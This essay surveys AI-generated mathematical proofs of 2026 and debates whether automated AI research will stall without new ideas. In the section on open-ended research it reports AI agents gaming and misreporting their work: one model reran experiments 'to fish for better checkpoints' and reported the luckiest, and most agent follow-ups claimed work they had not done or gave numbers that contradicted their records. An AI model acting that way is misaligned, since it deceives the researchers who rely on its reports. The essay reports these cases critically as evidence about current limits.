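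In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two $n$-bit numbers in about $n \log n$ steps, which most specialists thought was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written method that improves on it by a factor of $(\log n)^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-182}$ in the first version. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) finds the result plausible and considers the improvement enormous by the field's standards, because earlier improvements were by factors that grow even more slowly.

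The new method builds directly on Harvey's work, but Harvey gave up reading the paper and asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it. After two weeks of hard work, he understood only a small fraction of it. Claude could answer detailed questions about the whole paper within minutes, which suggests that other AI systems might reuse an idea well before people understand it.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

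A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point closest to a given location can be extremely hard, and some modern encryption relies on this. An arbitrary grid takes many numbers to describe, so engineers often use structured lattices, in which an algebraic rule generates many directions from a few. In two dimensions, the rule could be multiplication by $\sqrt{-1}$, which gives a second direction a quarter turn from the first. Current US standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers use a symbol $x$ with $x^{256} = -1$, so one list of 256 numbers determines 256 directions.

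In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that uses this structure to attack such lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the algorithm. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the structure.

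In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed the algorithm. Its running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Doubling $n$ from 1,024 to 2,048, for example, raises $n^{\log_2 n}$ from $2^{100}$ to only $2^{121}$, while a method that takes $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{1024}$ steps to $2^{2048}$.

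The new algorithm does not break the standards. The number of operations it needs rises very steeply with the number of components, and the standards gain security by adding components while keeping $n$ at 256. Breaking even the smallest versions with it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, far more than earlier attacks need. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon.

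Cryptographers had already defined the lattices and the problem. Lean was the verifier, though Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the formal statement may not match everything the paper claims, even if its proof is correct.

It is less clear what experts can reuse from the algorithm. Before the paper appeared, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reasoned in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm must be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. A later update, quoted in Tsai's (2026) *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, confirms that the running time grows much more slowly with $n$ than anyone had known or expected, but includes a warning about the overhead of adding components. Ryan calls the result a new line of attack that cryptographers still need to explore. These assessments cover the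 algorithm's speed and reach, but do not yet identify a concept that researchers could apply to other problems, of the kind Karingula and Lovett identified for 3SUM.

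## What the AI proofs of 2026 contain

Mathematicians had long expected that proving even a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis would take new concepts. AI proved a weak form in October 2026 and the full hypothesis in November. These two proofs are therefore good places to look for a concept invented by AI.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose input $s$ is a complex number. When the real part of $s$ is above 1, the function is the sum

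$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and Bernhard Riemann showed how to extend it to other inputs. The inputs at which it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. To see this, add up the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda(n)$, which the proof about primitive sets also used, over all $n$ up to $x$. Apart from small terms,

$$\sum_{n \le x} \Lambda(n) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

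where $\rho$ runs over the zeros with real parts between 0 and 1. The trend is $x$, and each zero adds a wave around it. A zero with real part $\beta$ produces a wave whose height grows like $x^\beta$.

In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all these zeros have real part ½. This would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* requires only that no zero has a real part above $1 - \delta$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, however small. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

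The weaker statement allows much higher waves than the full hypothesis does. If $\delta$ were 0.01, the waves at $x = 10^{1000}$ could be around $10^{990}$ high, rather than $10^{500}$. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker one. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes Terence Tao calling the result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years".

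OpenAI released the proof with other results on 6 October. Experts have worked through it, which is unusual for a recent AI proof. It relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered. Quanta Magazine reports that it introduced no new concepts but revealed hidden connections between old ones. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Dunn and Radziwiłł are well placed to recognise what is old in the proof because some of it is their own work. Nothing in their accounts suggests that they mistook a new idea for a variant of a technique they knew, though experts may be prone to this. The proof therefore looks like what Boden calls combinational creativity. The proof about primitive sets was of the same type but solved a much smaller problem.

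### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. It was released as 175,187 files of Lean code, without a paper.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the proof's code within a day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The communities said they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof", but did not name any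 of those ideas.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore adds no new axiom like Cantor's assumption that infinite sets exist, but it could still contain a new concept like complex numbers or non-Euclidean geometry.

### A chain of a thousand lifts

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but with some multiplicity $m$, as $(x-3)^m$ is at 3. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity, so the number of solutions $N$ satisfies

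$$N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

If the degree is 10,000 and the multiplicity is 50, there are at most 200 solutions. Mathematicians check the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. This step has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a number like 7 in a useful way.

The new proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts. A theta lift is an established procedure for turning one automorphic form (a function with a very rich set of symmetries) into another with different symmetries. Alpöge had guided the work towards chains of lifts, in which each lift has the same effect as adding a little multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expects the length alone to astonish other mathematicians.

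*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps how the rest of the argument uses these chains. The chains help to bound combinations of sums like

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \log y + (1 + \gamma)\,y,$$

where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The terms nearly cancel. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$. When $y$ is a million, the sum over primes is about 12.2 million, and $G(y)$ can be no more than about 46 away from 1.8.

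The proof shows that suitable combinations of these sums stay below $x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$ throughout certain ranges of $x$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and the ranges can start at arbitrarily large $x$. The proof needs no matching lower bound, because a zero with real part above ½ would add a wave whose crests eventually exceed the upper bound. Waves from different zeros could partly cancel one another, so the proof uses a standard transform to separate them. This rules out zeros with real part above ½, and a known mirror symmetry then rules out those with real part below ½.

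Most of these ingredients are old. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The best candidate for a new concept is the use of the long chain of lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. It might be a new basic idea about whole numbers, or only a clever use of an established procedure.

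### What its definitions would show

Nobody can decide this yet, because nobody fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. He said he had little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms it uses. When he had Claude write the argument out in ordinary mathematical language, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than two years to read at 300 pages a day. The first theorem began with the statement that a number different from ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge decided to release only the Lean code, and plans to write a proper account once he has understood and simplified the argument.

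The size of the code is a poor guide to its contents. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove at most about 8%. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein checked that it proves the same five theorems.

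Someone looking for a new concept could go through the definitions in the shorter version. Rubinstein's census of the published results that the original proof uses should help to rule out the old ones. Many definitions in a formal proof save only a few lines, but one that kept the proof from becoming a thousand times longer would deserve a name.

Doing this by hand was impractical for the original. The theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations, so a mathematician who spent one minute on each would need about twelve years of full-time work. The rewritten version is more manageable, but even a complete list would show only which ideas this proof needs, not whether they are useful for anything else.

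People are making progress on the explanation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an average taken only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It also restates the remaining estimate for the chains of theta lifts in a simpler form, but does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound. The part people can now follow is mostly familiar, and the hard estimate, where a new concept is most likely to be, is still written mainly in Lean.

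### Fluids, permanents and counterexamples

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example because its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that such a breakdown is possible.

The novelty that readers see in that proof is hard to establish because the written proof does not correspond to the Lean proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in a paper that Torres describes. Lean's check guarantees the theorem, but an idea in the manuscript may play no part in the proof that Lean accepted, so the manuscript cannot show which concepts that proof needed.

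Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results the same day, also with substantial help from AI. They showed that several fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement and traced the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach is to add small, rapid ripples to a flow, let the flow amplify them until they dominate, then add still smaller ripples to those. If the stages take half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one second. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rougher force for similar equations, which Alpöge and Buckmaster replaced with a smooth one.

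In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Their proof starts with a computed flow that nearly repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao described this as one of the paths experts had expected. In both cases, AI helped complete a plan people already had.

A proof released on 23 November is about matrices. The determinant of the 2×2 matrix with rows $(p, q)$ and $(r, s)$ is $ps - qr$, and its *permanent* is $ps + qr$. For larger matrices, both are sums of the same products, but in the determinant half of them have minus signs. A 20×20 matrix has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of these products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant with roughly 3,000 multiplications, and theorists had suspected since the 1970s that the permanent has no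 comparable shortcut. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP, and Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it.

A proof that no shortcut exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it is a natural place for a new concept to appear. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem, "for now", the most important result of the year in his field, but that leaves open whether the proof contains a new idea. The theorem's statement uses concepts that Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1970s.

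Disproofs tend to leave less room for new concepts, or at least to need them less. In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős that had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). In the summer, according to TechSpot, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. This conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$, which another polynomial map can undo by subtracting $y^2$. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map that passes a simple test with derivatives can be undone by another polynomial map. A counterexample is itself a polynomial map, a familiar kind of object even if nobody had seen that one before. Finding it could still have required a new concept, but one could not tell from the counterexample alone.

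OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. According to Torres, most of its 377 results came from a single prompt. People had already stated the open problems and defined the objects in them, so any new concept would have to be inside a proof. Few of the proofs have had the kind of expert reading that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis received, so the release may contain new concepts that nobody has noticed.

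### How far old concepts reach

The proofs that experts have read suggest that existing concepts are enough to prove more than almost anyone thought. During an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a lesser result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic described as extending "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

The theorems follow from accepted axioms, so they were already deducible from what people knew. But without a new concept, a proof can still be too long to find or read, as with Boolos's inference. Surprisingly, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis short enough to find and read did not require inventing such a concept.

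However, this evidence comes mainly from successes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on fewer than one in ten. Some of the rest may need only more computing power or a better model, while others may need a concept that nobody has yet. A list of solved problems cannot show how many are of each kind.

People working on a problem may also invent concepts that the problem doesn't require. In the 1940s André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to prove the finite version of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's later method for the same problem used only polynomials. Weil's foundations were therefore not strictly necessary for the theorem, but mathematicians would have been much worse off without them.

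Tao (2026) raised a related worry about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI announced its result. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so a theorem about exotic breakdowns would not greatly change weather forecasts. The problem is valuable mostly because working on it leads to further advances, and an AI solution could spoil it for that purpose. If Tao is right, an AI that solves such problems without new concepts could also leave people with fewer reasons to invent them.

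### Whether an answer is an advance

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *After Math* (2026) and deny that AI has really solved these problems. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a valid derivation that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Nobody used to be able to produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding the main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. On this view, a Lean file gives mathematicians an answer, but a solution must also be intelligible.

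They add that even an intelligible proof would not mean AI had "solved" mathematics, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask questions and connect distant fields. They made this argument about Navier–Stokes in September and extended it to the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so the main immediate consequence of the AI proof is that some theorems no longer have to mention the assumption. He also quotes Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Few people doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians mainly hoped that a proof would explain why it was true.

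But a logical proof is worth more than this suggests. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. De Toffoli and Duede accept that readable arguments can fail in this way, and require a solution to be both correct and intelligible. Still, the people now simplifying Alpöge's proof know that it contains a correct argument, which nobody could have said about any earlier attempt.

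Their objection also depends on how long a proof stays unreadable, and "empty triumph" may describe only a few months of 2026. The rewritten version appeared five days after the original, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof about a related fluid equation together with their Lean code. James Maynard, a leading number theorist whom Romero quotes, thinks the Riemann proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

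Whether people understand a proof is a separate question from whether it contains anything new. Experts understand the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and found no new concept in it. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis could contain a major new concept that nobody has recognised yet. De Toffoli and Duede have a good argument that mathematics has gained less from these proofs than the headlines suggest, but it does not show that machines cannot invent concepts.

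### Whether mathematicians adopt the concept

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has suggested a more direct sign, writing that it would be surprising if mathematicians started reading lots of concepts directly out of language models' reasoning, found them interesting and used them in further theory. That is a narrower achievement than proving something new and difficult. When a reader asked whether AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems had changed this assessment, Benson-Tilsen replied that they had changed it very little. This was before the larger proofs of the autumn.

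Some cases from 2026 come close to inventing a new concept. In the paper about primitive sets, the random divisions from the AI-assisted proof became a named object, the von Mangoldt chain. Selected-entry matrix multiplication, the task that Karingula and Lovett drew from Claude's algorithm for 3SUM, goes further because it applies to many problems. In both cases, AI found the method, and people did much of the work of turning it into a concept.

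The chain of theta lifts is the most ambitious of the three. Holtz was reworking it twelve days after Alpöge released the proof, and hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). So far, though, mathematicians are trying to understand one proof. Alpöge also guided the work for months and led it towards the setting in which the chains appeared, so it would be hard to credit the concept to Claude alone.

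In these cases, mathematicians have not taken lots of concepts directly from a model and built theories on them. It is early to expect this, since most of the proofs are only weeks old and Cantor's transfinite ordinals took years to gain acceptance. The form of the proofs also makes ideas harder to pick up. Jay reports that only one of the 175,187 files in the original Riemann proof contained any comments, so readers had very little explanation to learn from.

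Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the sign would be conclusive. Some concepts that mathematicians find interesting may turn out to be fairly easy to reach, just as some hard theorems did. A theorem that relied on a long chain of theta lifts and was about something other than prime numbers would be much better evidence than another simplification of the same proof.

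## What this means for automating AI research

Nobody yet knows whether the AI proofs of 2026 contain a new concept, but AI companies already delegate part of their own research to AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They monitor training runs well but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. If agents eventually do all of this work, each generation of AI could build the next one faster. Sceptics expect the process to stall before then because of the kind of ideas it needs.

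### The stall argument

The sceptical case runs as follows:

1. AI that can do all the intellectual work people do needs basic ideas that nobody has yet.
2. Current AI systems cannot originate such ideas.
3. Automated research will therefore use up what existing ideas allow, then stall until people supply the next one.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends a cautious version of this in his exchange with Abram Demski. Silicon doesn't contain the algorithms of a mind unless someone puts them there, just as steel doesn't turn into a bridge by chance. Evolution found those algorithms through an immense search that tested whole brains over whole lifetimes. People have found only a few, and the success of language models is weak evidence that we now have the rest. When a model does well at a task that seemed to require general intelligence, the task may have required less of it than we thought.

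Benson-Tilsen also doubts that models can learn the missing algorithms from human writing. Mathematicians publish theorems but leave out nearly all the failed attempts that led to them, so their writing contains little of the process of discovery. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards weakens this point, because it trains a model on its own attempts, including the failed ones. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights separately supports the second premise.

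Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed widely about how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. Benson-Tilsen gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to it by 2030, and understood Demski to think there was a 60% chance of reaching it by then.

### Backpropagation, transformers and reasoning training

The plausibility of the first premise depends on how large an idea has to be to count as basic. AI's history has some landmarks for comparison.

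*Backpropagation* is the method that tells a network how to change its weights. Training needs to know how much the error $E$ would change if each weight changed slightly. Trying the weights one at a time would take a billion runs of a network with a billion weights. The chain rule of calculus avoids this. If a weight $w$ affects $y$, which affects $z$, which affects the error, then

$$\frac{dE}{dw} = \frac{dE}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dw}.$$

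Every weight that acts through $z$ shares the factor $dE/dz$, so a program that works backwards from the error can compute that factor once and reuse it. The program gets all billion slopes with roughly the computation of three runs.

The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. Early artificial neurons were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually changed nothing and the slopes were zero. Researchers had to replace this on-off response with a smooth curve.

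The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. It builds a new description of each token by averaging information $v_j$ from the tokens it can see:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and the network learns how to calculate it. If two tokens score 2 and 0, they get weights of 88% and 12%. Translation systems already used this operation, called attention, to help networks that processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing, which let computers process all the words of a training text at once.

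Reasoning training, which became prominent in 2024, combined existing methods. Models could already write out their reasoning, programs could already check answers, and reinforcement learning was decades old.

All three are explicit definitions on the logical scale, unlike the assumption that infinite sets exist, because anyone who knew calculus and a programming language could already express them. In Boden's terms they are mostly combinations, though backpropagation and the transformer also involved dropping a rule, as Kekulé did with benzene.

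This does not refute the first premise, because human-level AI could still need a leap as large as Cantor's even though past progress in AI did not. But it does show that the argument can switch between two meanings of "basic idea". If transformers count, it is quite plausible that AI research needs more such ideas, but much less plausible that AI systems cannot find them. DiscoRL has already found a learning rule that beats human-designed ones, and Claude's algorithm for 3SUM gave theorists a reusable idea of about that size. If only ideas like the transfinite ordinals count, no AI system has clearly produced one, but AI research has not needed one so far.

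### Whether uncreative systems can speed up the search

Demski thinks automated research could take off even if AI stays uncreative. AI would do the programming and run the experiments, which would free people to think. Changes as large as the introduction of reasoning training would then arrive more and more often. He also thinks current models are already slightly creative and will improve.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that automation could speed up the search for the missing ideas, but thinks it unlikely to much more than double the speed, because ten times as much free time does not produce ten times as many deep ideas. In this view, most researchers never have a deep idea, a lucky one has one, and each idea takes a long struggle with a problem. Benson-Tilsen also believes that the companies are not looking for these ideas, so doing their current work three times faster would matter little.

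Someone at an earlier live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski compared the discussion to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen would name a weakness of language models, Demski would suggest a remedy, and another weakness would always remain. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks it favours him, because researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again. His reply works if the weaknesses are many and separate. But if one deep idea is missing, researchers could remedy every weakness that a benchmark can show and still not find that idea.

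The AI landmarks above fit Demski's picture better than Benson-Tilsen's. Several people came up with backpropagation independently, and a team developed the transformer from an idea only a few years old. These look like ideas that a busy field finds sooner when testing them takes little effort. General relativity looks more like what Benson-Tilsen has in mind, since Einstein took eight years to get from imagining a falling observer to the final equations.

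### How soon people might supply the next idea

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander accepted for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough and that AI needs a new paradigm. He asked in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* how long people would then have to wait for one. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where one knows little except how long something has lasted. If $t$ years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than $x$ further years is

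$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

The transformer was nine years old, so there is a 50% chance that an equally large idea arrives within nine more years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within sixteen years and 25% within about five. Many people who expect language models to be enough give similar dates, so needing a new paradigm is not a good reason to stop worrying.

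Alexander thinks the real wait could be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT also went into building larger models, and a new design could use today's computers straight away.

The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next breakthrough of the transformer's size takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one of deep learning's size takes more than 48. The estimate depends on which past breakthrough we count from. Counting from reasoning training in 2024 gives an even chance of the next breakthrough within two years. Benson-Tilsen also thinks several ideas are missing. If AI needs two ideas of the transformer's size and they arrive independently, the chance of having both within three years is about 6%, compared with 25% for one.

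Even so, Alexander's argument doesn't require AI to originate anything, so both premises of the sceptical case could be true and the stall might still last only a few years. Timing also matters, Demski argues, because spending on computing clusters cannot keep growing exponentially much beyond 2030. If no breakthrough has come by then, he expects the yearly chance of one to drop.

### Research judgement in TasteVal

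Evidence about the second premise should come from watching models do research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of doing research.

They wrote eight new AI research tasks, which they keep secret, and published a similar example. It asks for 500 million tokens to be chosen from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, then reports back, which separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours overall.

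Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they got there, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

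To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjust a known recipe, "Composed" ones combine known parts, "Modified" ones change the structure of a known part, and "Invented" ones contain a structural part absent from the literature. None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts.

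The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the models' lack of inventions is hard to interpret. If one human project in fifty contained a real invention, the chance of seeing none in 24 projects would be $0.98^{24}$, or 62%. The experiment shows that models rarely or never invent on such tasks, but not that people do so more often. Reasoning training would probably count as Composed on this scale, and the transformer perhaps only as Modified, so research could advance a great deal without a single Invented submission.

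TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, where an ontological leap often starts, and gives the researcher a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real gains from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

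If the recent trend continues, the effect on forecasts is large. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress might unfold. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that unmeasured skills, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the measured ones, which contradicts the stall argument.

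### Verifiable and open-ended research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of automated research cover only tasks that a program can check.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on two unpublished papers. An agent received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering alone, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

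The agents had bigger problems than originality, which was one paper's best mark at 3 out of 4. They proposed good hypotheses, much like the directions the human authors had taken, but rejected them on poor evidence from tests on small or artificial datasets. Saccheri made a similar mistake when he drew the wrong conclusion from the right theorems. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for running the model. When automated reviewers criticised a design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

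Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training method that performed as well as one in a recent human paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, each had 3,000 chip-hours. The best method, from Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gains after allowing for slower training, and seems to have been copied from older methods. Fable repeated nearly identical runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and reported the luckiest. Newer models that had probably read the paper in training also fell short of the paper's results, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

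Agents show the same weakness in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at American national laboratories set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all of its conditions, and 114 had integrity problems, most often claims of work that the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records.

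These results show that the gap exists, but they are weaker evidence that it is growing. In a rough comparison from TasteVal, the multiplier rose eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 on four tasks with visible scores, and about ninefold on the same tasks with the scoring hidden. But hiding the score makes a task only mildly open-ended, because someone else has still chosen the question. Newer models have also overtaken those used by the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

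### A bottleneck model

Suppose a fraction $f$ of research time goes on leaps that only people can make, at the usual human speed, and that automation makes everything else $s$ times faster. Work that used to take one year then takes $f + (1-f)/s$ years, so the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a research programme would have lasted ten years and $s$ is 20. If leaps took up one of those years, the other nine shrink to 0.45, and the programme takes 1.45 years, a speed-up of 6.9. If leaps took up three years, the other seven shrink to 0.35, and the programme takes 3.35 years, a speed-up of only 3.0.

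| Share of time spent on leaps | Speed-up with $s = 20$ | Speed-up with $s = 200$ | Limit for any $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Benson-Tilsen's guess of at most a factor of two corresponds to spending about half of research time on leaps. But in this model, even if AI can't make leaps at all, research slows rather than stops, as long as people keep supplying ideas.

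Nobody has measured $f$, and the model leaves out a lot. It ignores how unpredictably deep ideas come, and it assumes that the two kinds of work take turns, whereas a field can keep improving its current methods while a few people look for the next ones. Demski would object that automation also speeds up the leaps. If people make them twice as fast because testing ideas takes less effort, the speed-up for $f = 0.3$ rises from 3.0 to 5.4. Automation could also slow the leaps down. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot warns that institutions may train fewer young scientists once machines can do a doctoral student's work, which would eventually leave fewer people able to make leaps.

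Experiments also need chips, and a faster researcher still has to wait for a training run to finish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) account for this limit and for ideas getting harder to find. They also include a feedback loop missing from the simple formula, in which better AI does better research, which makes better AI. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on a general index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase per point at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

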